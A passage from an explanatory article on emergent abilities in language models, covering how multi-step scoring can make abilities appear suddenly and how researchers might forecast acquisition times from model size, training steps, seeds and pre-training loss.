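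The smaller model used about 1.3 times as much computation as the larger one, by the 6 × parameters × tokens formula. The scores rise when plotted against computation but fall when plotted against parameters, so a model less than half the size has an ability that the larger one seems to lack. The two models come from different companies and differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't show that the extra tokens caused the higher score.

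This benchmark probably also has the scoring problem. A model that gets each of seven steps right 52% of the time gets the final answer right 1% of the time. At 92% per step, it gets the final answer right 56% of the time, which is what OpenAI's o1 scored on the seven-step questions. Son and colleagues fitted a straight line to the smaller models' accuracy at each step, and the line predicted the larger models' accuracy at every step except the last. They suggest that accumulated errors cause the apparent jump.

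### Forecasting acquisition times

People who forecast AI capabilities often want to know how large a model must be before it can do something. When a model has to acquire an ability before training ends, the answer also depends on how long it trains. In the table of invented waiting times, "this ability emerges at 160 million parameters" is roughly right for 143,000 steps and wrong for the other two training budgets. Forecasters would do better to give a distribution of acquisition times for each model size, for example by estimating that half of all runs with 31 million parameters acquire the ability within 143,000 steps.

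Researchers could estimate that distribution by training several seeds at each of a few small sizes and recording when each run first passes the test, treating runs that never pass as censored. They could then fit how the typical wait and its spread change with size, and calculate the chance of success for a planned model and budget. *Random Scaling* similarly recommends predicting both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. On its counting task, the average score at first fell as the networks got wider because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. A forecast based on the average alone would not have separated these two trends.

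The forecast must also allow for runs that never succeed, as a cure model does. Otherwise it will predict success for any network that trains for long enough, including one with too few layers.

Pre-training loss is easier to forecast with, since researchers can predict it fairly well from model size and the number of training tokens. If Du and colleagues are right that some abilities begin to appear at a particular loss, researchers can estimate when a planned model will acquire such an ability by predicting when it will reach that loss. Du and colleagues warn, however, that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different data. The clusters across seeds suggest another source of error, because two runs can reach the same loss when only one has the ability.

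When a model acquires an ability also depends on its training data. In a preliminary test with four seeds, Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on synthetic sequences before ordinary text. The models tended to learn to complete repeated words sooner, even counting the extra synthetic tokens, but did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists sooner.

A forecast of this kind will be hard to check for the largest models, because a developer may train only one model at that size, and a 60% chance of an ability is compatible with either result. The Pythia study covers simple tasks and models below one billion parameters, so extending its acquisition times to complex abilities in much larger models would be a guess. A large model's failure on a test reflects one run at one point in its training, and the same model may pass after more training.
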